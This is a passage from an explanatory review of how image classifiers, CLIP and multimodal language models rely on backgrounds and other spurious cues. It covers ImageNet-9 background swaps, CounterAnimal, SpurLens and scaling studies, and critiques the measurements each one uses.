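Using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. Many of the gains were tiny. On CelebA, the gain over group DRO was 0.19 points, equivalent to less than one of the 180 blond men in the test set. The largest of the four outright wins was 1.9 points, or about 12 birds, on Waterbirds, where the closest benchmark was the clone. On MetaShift, the chosen method scored 7.7 points below balanced sampling, a larger gap than all the gains over balanced sampling combined. Always using balanced sampling would have given a higher average than following the closest benchmark.

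## Natural photographs and large pretrained models

Waterbirds, Spawrious and UrbanCars have a set proportion of images for each pairing of object and background. Photographs collected from the web don't, so failures on these three datasets don't show how much ordinary classifiers rely on the background. To measure that, researchers have moved objects between real photographs and compared unedited photographs of the same object in different surroundings.

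### Moving objects between ImageNet photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test called ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs per class. A program traced the outline of each object, and the researchers pasted the object onto the background of another photograph. To make background-only images, they covered the object with repeated strips of its surroundings. They avoided programs that generate new content to fill the gap, because such a program might have learned to put an insect on a flower.

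Their main measure is the *background gap*, the difference in accuracy between objects pasted onto a background from their own class and objects pasted onto a background from a random class. Pasting leaves similar flaws in both sets, so the effects of those flaws should largely cancel out. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet with one trained only on photographs of the nine classes.

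| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Nobody had deliberately paired classes with backgrounds in either training set, yet both networks did worse when the background came from a random class. The ImageNet network, however, lost 13.9 points when the object was moved to another background of its own class, more than twice the background gap. Some of that loss probably comes from rough edges around the pasted objects, and some may come from unsuitable scenery, since "bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes and a gull could be pasted onto a hedge from a photograph of a sparrow.

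The background-only images still reveal the size of the missing object, and a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on them, compared with 11% for random guessing. Networks trained only on backgrounds scored between 40% and 50%, so the scenery itself carries a good deal of information.

Xiao and colleagues tried to explain why the ImageNet network had the smaller gap. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images made no noticeable difference.

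Two other results can exaggerate how much networks rely on the background. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. That is the worst case from a search over many backgrounds, and the same kind of network still classified about three quarters of objects correctly on random ones. The researchers also estimate that a network needed the background to classify 35% of the photographs. This figure counts every photograph that the network classified correctly in its original form but incorrectly with a random background, so it includes errors caused by pasting or by a misleading new background.

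Among five ImageNet-trained networks, the more accurate ones extracted more information from backgrounds, but a wrong background misled them less often. The least accurate network scored 67.9% on ImageNet and 15.7% on background-only images, with a background gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate scored 80.0% and 20.6%, with a gap of 7.8 points.

The gap could be smaller even if the background had just as much influence on the networks' scores. In the invented bird classifier described earlier, with the threshold at 0, accuracy is 99.9% on the usual background and 84.1% on the other. If the bird's average contribution rose from 2 to 3, the two accuracies would be almost 100% and 97.7%. The gap would fall from 16 points to 2, although the background would still move the score by the same amount.

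Training on objects with random backgrounds made classifiers rely less on the background. It raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues later reported that retraining only the last layer of large ImageNet-trained networks also significantly reduced their reliance on backgrounds, and took only minutes on a single graphics processor. This suggests that, as on Waterbirds, the networks' features already contained much of the information needed to recognize the objects.

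### Bird feeders labeled as hummingbirds

A cow on a beach tests whether a classifier misses an object when its usual surroundings are absent. A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and report an absent object because its usual surroundings are present. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for cues that can cause this second mistake. They call these cues *harmful* spurious features.

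For each class, they looked for combinations of a network's features that varied strongly among the training images. They then generated a picture that activated each combination, starting from plain gray. A person marked a combination as spurious if its picture mainly showed something other than the class and a check of the training images confirmed this. Checking all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 combinations in 233 classes.

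Bird feeders are visible in at least 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs. Four networks labeled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even when a bee was sitting on the feeder and "bee" was an available answer. They similarly labeled pictures of graffiti as "freight car" and pictures of eucalyptus leaves as "koala". An ordinary test set would not reveal these mistakes, because it contains few pictures of feeders without hummingbirds.

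Neuhaus and colleagues then chose 100 of the cues and collected 75 photographs of each, none showing the object. They measured how well a network's probability for the class separates these photographs from real examples of the class, using a score called the AUC, for which 1 is perfect. For hummingbirds and feeders, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hummingbird photograph gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a randomly chosen feeder photograph.

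| Network | Training images | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, helped considerably. One reason may be that ImageNet-21k includes a class for bird feeders. A network limited to the standard 1,000 classes has no correct label for a feeder without birds or insects, so some of its mistakes come from the limited set of labels. The photographs of bees are clearer evidence of reliance on the background, because a correct label was available and the network gave a different one.

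The scores probably exaggerate how often such mistakes occur, because the researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four selected networks had mislabeled it. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt, and networks similar to those four are likely to do especially badly on the collection.

Different networks tend to lose accuracy on the same classes when common spurious cues are missing. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted natural photographs by how strongly they showed such cues and compared the accuracy of 89 models on photographs with and without them. The accuracy gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This suggests that the training photographs matter more than the details of any one network. Another possible explanation is that photographs without the usual cue are harder for every network, for example because the object is smaller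 or partly hidden.

### Why CLIP can fail on Waterbirds without training on it

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions instead of a fixed list of classes. It has one network for images and one for text, and training brings the outputs for an image and its caption close together. To classify a picture, a user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a cow". CLIP then picks the description whose output is most similar to the picture's:

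$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \text{similarity}\big(\text{image network}(x),\; \text{text network}(\text{description of } c)\big)$$

This is called *zero-shot* classification, because the model needs no training examples for the task. A classifier fitted to CLIP's features with 16 examples per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust to changes in the data.

Zero-shot CLIP has not trained on the correlation between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, so the dataset is a different test for it than for models that have. CLIP's errors may come from a similar correlation in web data, from unclear class names, or from unfamiliarity with images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

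*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's accuracy for all four groups. The table compares it with the results Le and colleagues obtained with ordinary training on Waterbirds.

| Group | CLIP without training on Waterbirds | Ordinary training on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 70.1% | 72.9% |
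| Waterbirds on water | 88.3% | 96.5% |

Changing the background lowered CLIP's accuracy by 8.6 points for landbirds and 18.2 for waterbirds. These drops are about two thirds and three quarters as large, respectively, as those of the trained network, so a model can be sensitive to these backgrounds without a training set built to link them to the labels. The measured accuracy probably understates how well CLIP recognizes waterbirds on both backgrounds. Some towhees and meadowlarks are mislabeled as waterbirds, so a model that identifies them correctly is marked wrong, and CLIP could not learn these labeling errors from the training set.

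Reported scores for CLIP vary widely between studies. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for a large version and 72.9% for a smaller one. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 31.5%, close to the 35.2% that Păduraru and colleagues found.

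Roder and Schweighofer's result is weak evidence about whether CLIP relies on backgrounds. CLIP's average accuracy in their test was 60.0%, while a program that always answered "landbird" would get 77.8% on the usual test set. Their CLIP classifier must have mislabeled at least 32% of the landbirds, compared with fewer than 10% on either background in the table above. The difference is most likely due to the wording of the descriptions and the version of CLIP.

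Rubinstein and colleagues also tried removing the background. A segmentation program outlined every object in a picture, and CLIP classified each cut-out on plain gray. Worst-group accuracy rose to 96.0% for the larger version of CLIP, but the researchers used the correct label to decide which cut-out to keep. When they chose it without the label, accuracy was 86.8%, only 3.2 points higher than with the full picture. Using the label may explain why 96.0% is higher than the roughly 93% that a perfect bird classifier would score. If a picture of a towhee is labeled "waterbird", the procedure can keep a cut-out of something else that looks more like a waterbird.

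### CounterAnimal

Tests with pasted birds don't show whether CLIP also fails on natural photographs. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 45 kinds of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labeled each background as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass or sky. For each animal, they kept only the two backgrounds on which a particular CLIP model was most and least accurate. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs with the easier backgrounds and 5,926 with the harder ones.

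That CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Across all 45 animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%.

The researchers had used the same model's mistakes to choose the groups, which exaggerates its drop in accuracy. They kept any animal for which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The groups averaged about 159 and 132 photographs, and at those sizes a 5-point difference is about one standard error. Some of the selected differences are therefore probably due to chance, although chance cannot explain an average drop of 30 points.

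Wang and colleagues also tested models that had not been used in the selection, and repeated the selection using the mistakes of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on both versions of the dataset.

| Model | Training data | Groups chosen by CLIP's errors | Groups chosen by the ResNet-50's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the first groups) | LAION-400M | 30.18 | 19.71 |
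| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 15.10 | 14.12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, high resolution | DFN-5B | 6.56 | 9.36 |
| ResNet-50 (chose the second groups) | ImageNet | 15.37 | 27.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.65 | 12.67 |

In the paper's main comparison, ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal. With the second set of groups, CLIP generally looks more robust. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of models learn different spurious features and need different tests. Because the ranking depends on which set of groups is used, neither set can show which kind of model relies less on backgrounds overall.

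*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers did, although ambiguous words such as "crane" and text in images misled CLIP more than they misled the linear classifiers. Neuhaus and colleagues had found some of the test cues using ImageNet networks, so the choice of cues may have favored CLIP.

Every model in the table does worse on the harder groups, including models that weren't used to choose those groups. It is still unclear whether the background causes the drop. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) notes that animals in the harder groups are often camouflaged and hard even for people to find. It also reports duplicates and pictures with no visible animal.

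Rubinstein and colleagues tested this objection by replacing the backgrounds with gray. The drop for a large CLIP model shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so the background seems to account for a little under half of it. The rest probably comes from harder views of the animals. This split is rough, because a camouflaged animal is also harder to cut out, and removing the background removes camouflage as well as misleading cues.

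Wang and colleagues' own search of web images gives mixed support to the idea that CLIP fails on rare backgrounds. Among the 100 images that best matched "polar bear", they counted 17 on snow and one on grass. For arctic foxes, they counted 23 on snow and 26 on grass, although CLIP did worse on grass.

The researchers also tested whether training on captions protects a model from spurious cues. In one experiment, shape and color each indicated the label for 90% of the training digits. A model trained with CLIP's method and one trained the ordinary way both scored 71.6% on test digits colored at random. Any advantage CLIP has in practice may therefore come from its data rather than its training method.

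### Missed objects and invented ones

Multimodal language models answer questions about pictures in words, so researchers can ask them directly whether an object is present. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, used this to measure missed objects separately from invented ones, which researchers call *hallucinations*. For each object, their method has five steps:

1. Ask GPT-4 to list 32 things that often appear with the object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and discard unsuitable ones.
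2. Use an object detector to score every photograph for each of these cues.
3. For each cue, take the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. Ask the model, in three different wordings, whether it sees the object, and compare the share of "yes" answers.
5. Keep the cue with the largest difference.

They measure missed objects using only photographs that contain the object, and invented objects using only photographs that don't. The table gives the results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, averaged over its object classes.

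| Model | Object recognized, cue present | Object recognized, cue absent | Object invented, cue present | Object invented, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All four models missed more objects when the cue was absent and hallucinated more when it was present. The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-4o-mini missed the most objects in both conditions but hallucinated fewer than LLaVA.

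Keeping only the cue with the largest difference exaggerates the gaps. If a model recognized an object in 90% of photographs whatever the surroundings, and the researchers tried 20 unrelated cues with 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, the largest gap would be about 8 points on average by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with random rankings and found that the gaps were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the gaps in the table. The evidence on invented objects is stronger, because the same procedure would produce a gap of only about 4 points if a model invented an object in 2% of photographs regardless of the cue.

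The rankings also don't isolate the effect of the cue, because the photographs in the two sets differ in other ways. For example, fire hydrants away from a road may be smaller, older or partly hidden. Hosseini and colleagues controlled for such differences, but less directly than a background swap would.

Neither telling a model which cue was misleading nor asking it to describe the picture first substantially reduced the gaps. Simple classifiers fitted to the output of an image network had gaps of a similar size, so the problem seems to begin before the language model produces an answer.

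They chose not to use Waterbirds because it was designed for classifiers trained on its own training set and, in their view, doesn't challenge multimodal models. But when Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background, its worst-group accuracy was still only 70.6%. We can't tell from their averages whether the background, the class names or the pasted pictures caused the errors, so Waterbirds can be hard for such a model without being a good test of its reliance on backgrounds.

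### Whether larger models do better

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 zero-shot models similar to CLIP, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and training sets of 13 million to 12.8 billion images. Besides ImageNet, the study used CelebA, where gender is the spurious attribute, and UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. The table gives rank correlations across the models, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

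| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were usually better on ImageNet, but size had almost no relationship to the score on UrbanCars. When two models differed only in the size of the image network, the larger one scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so a few large losses account for much of the average drop.

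How developers selected the training images seemed to matter more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion images, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars. Those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size, averaged 54.1%. The two averages come from different model designs, although Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering. When they kept the design fixed, models trained on filtered and larger collections also did better.

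Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars also depends on factors other than reliance on backgrounds. The researchers described country cars with phrases such as "a photo of a truck car", and some models may handle that odd wording better than others. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Differences in how they handle the class descriptions could explain part of that range, as with CLIP on Waterbirds.

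Wang and colleagues had found that larger CLIP models lost less accuracy in uncommon surroundings on CounterAnimal, while more training data alone did not reliably help. Both studies support carefully filtering the data, but their findings differ on whether model size or the amount of data matters more.

The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the smaller ViT-B/16 lost 20.0 percentage points of accuracy on CounterAnimal when animals appeared in uncommon surroundings, and the much larger ViT-bigG/14 lost 10.6. But the larger model's error rose by 85%, from 12.4% to 23.0%, while the smaller model's rose by 75%, from 26.8% to 46.8%. The larger model made about half as many mistakes in both settings, but this comparison gives no sign that it depends less on the surroundings. Wang and colleagues did find a benefit from size when they adjusted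 for accuracy on the easier photographs, so it remains unclear whether larger models rely less on the background.

### The cow on the beach in 2026

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, November 2026) is the most detailed recent test of objects in unsuitable places. The researchers cut objects from 918 ImageNet classes out of their photographs and pasted them onto 1,137 backgrounds. For each background, they ranked the objects by how closely networks associate them with the object originally there. On a jacamar's branch, for example, another bird ranks as a closer match than a television.

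All 35 models tested became less accurate as the object and the background became less related. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairings than for the most related ones, and CLIP followed the same pattern. Most of the decline came from natural scenes. In human surroundings, such as rooms and streets, accuracy more often rose when the object was unrelated to the background.

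Bersch and colleagues defined the distances using networks' own features. Distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve, so the result doesn't mean that models find a scene harder whenever a person would call it strange. Given only the backgrounds, six representative models picked the missing object correctly from 1,000 classes 13.3% of the time. However, a program had filled in the gap left by each object. Xiao and colleagues avoided that step because the filling might hint at what was there.

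The researchers also examined the internal workings of one model, which divides a picture into small patches. In some of its errors, many patches still pointed to the correct object. A method that used those patches recovered 5.7 points of accuracy on the images the researchers had analyzed. But in most of the extra errors in unrelated scenes, few patches pointed to the object.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 on animals in unusual places. The newest multimodal language model they tested is Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model from February 2026, and the only commercial one is GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. It is therefore unknown whether the strongest current models still fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

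The models tested so far make more mistakes when an object is in an unusual place, but they usually still recognize it. The best CLIP model on CounterAnimal correctly named 83.7% of the animals in the harder groups and 90.2% in the easier ones. Qwen3.5-9B recognized 83% to 88% of objects without their strongest cue, depending on the dataset, and 97% to 98% with it. The question given to Qwen already named the object, so its task was easier than that of the commercial tagging service that left "cow" out of its five labels in 2018.
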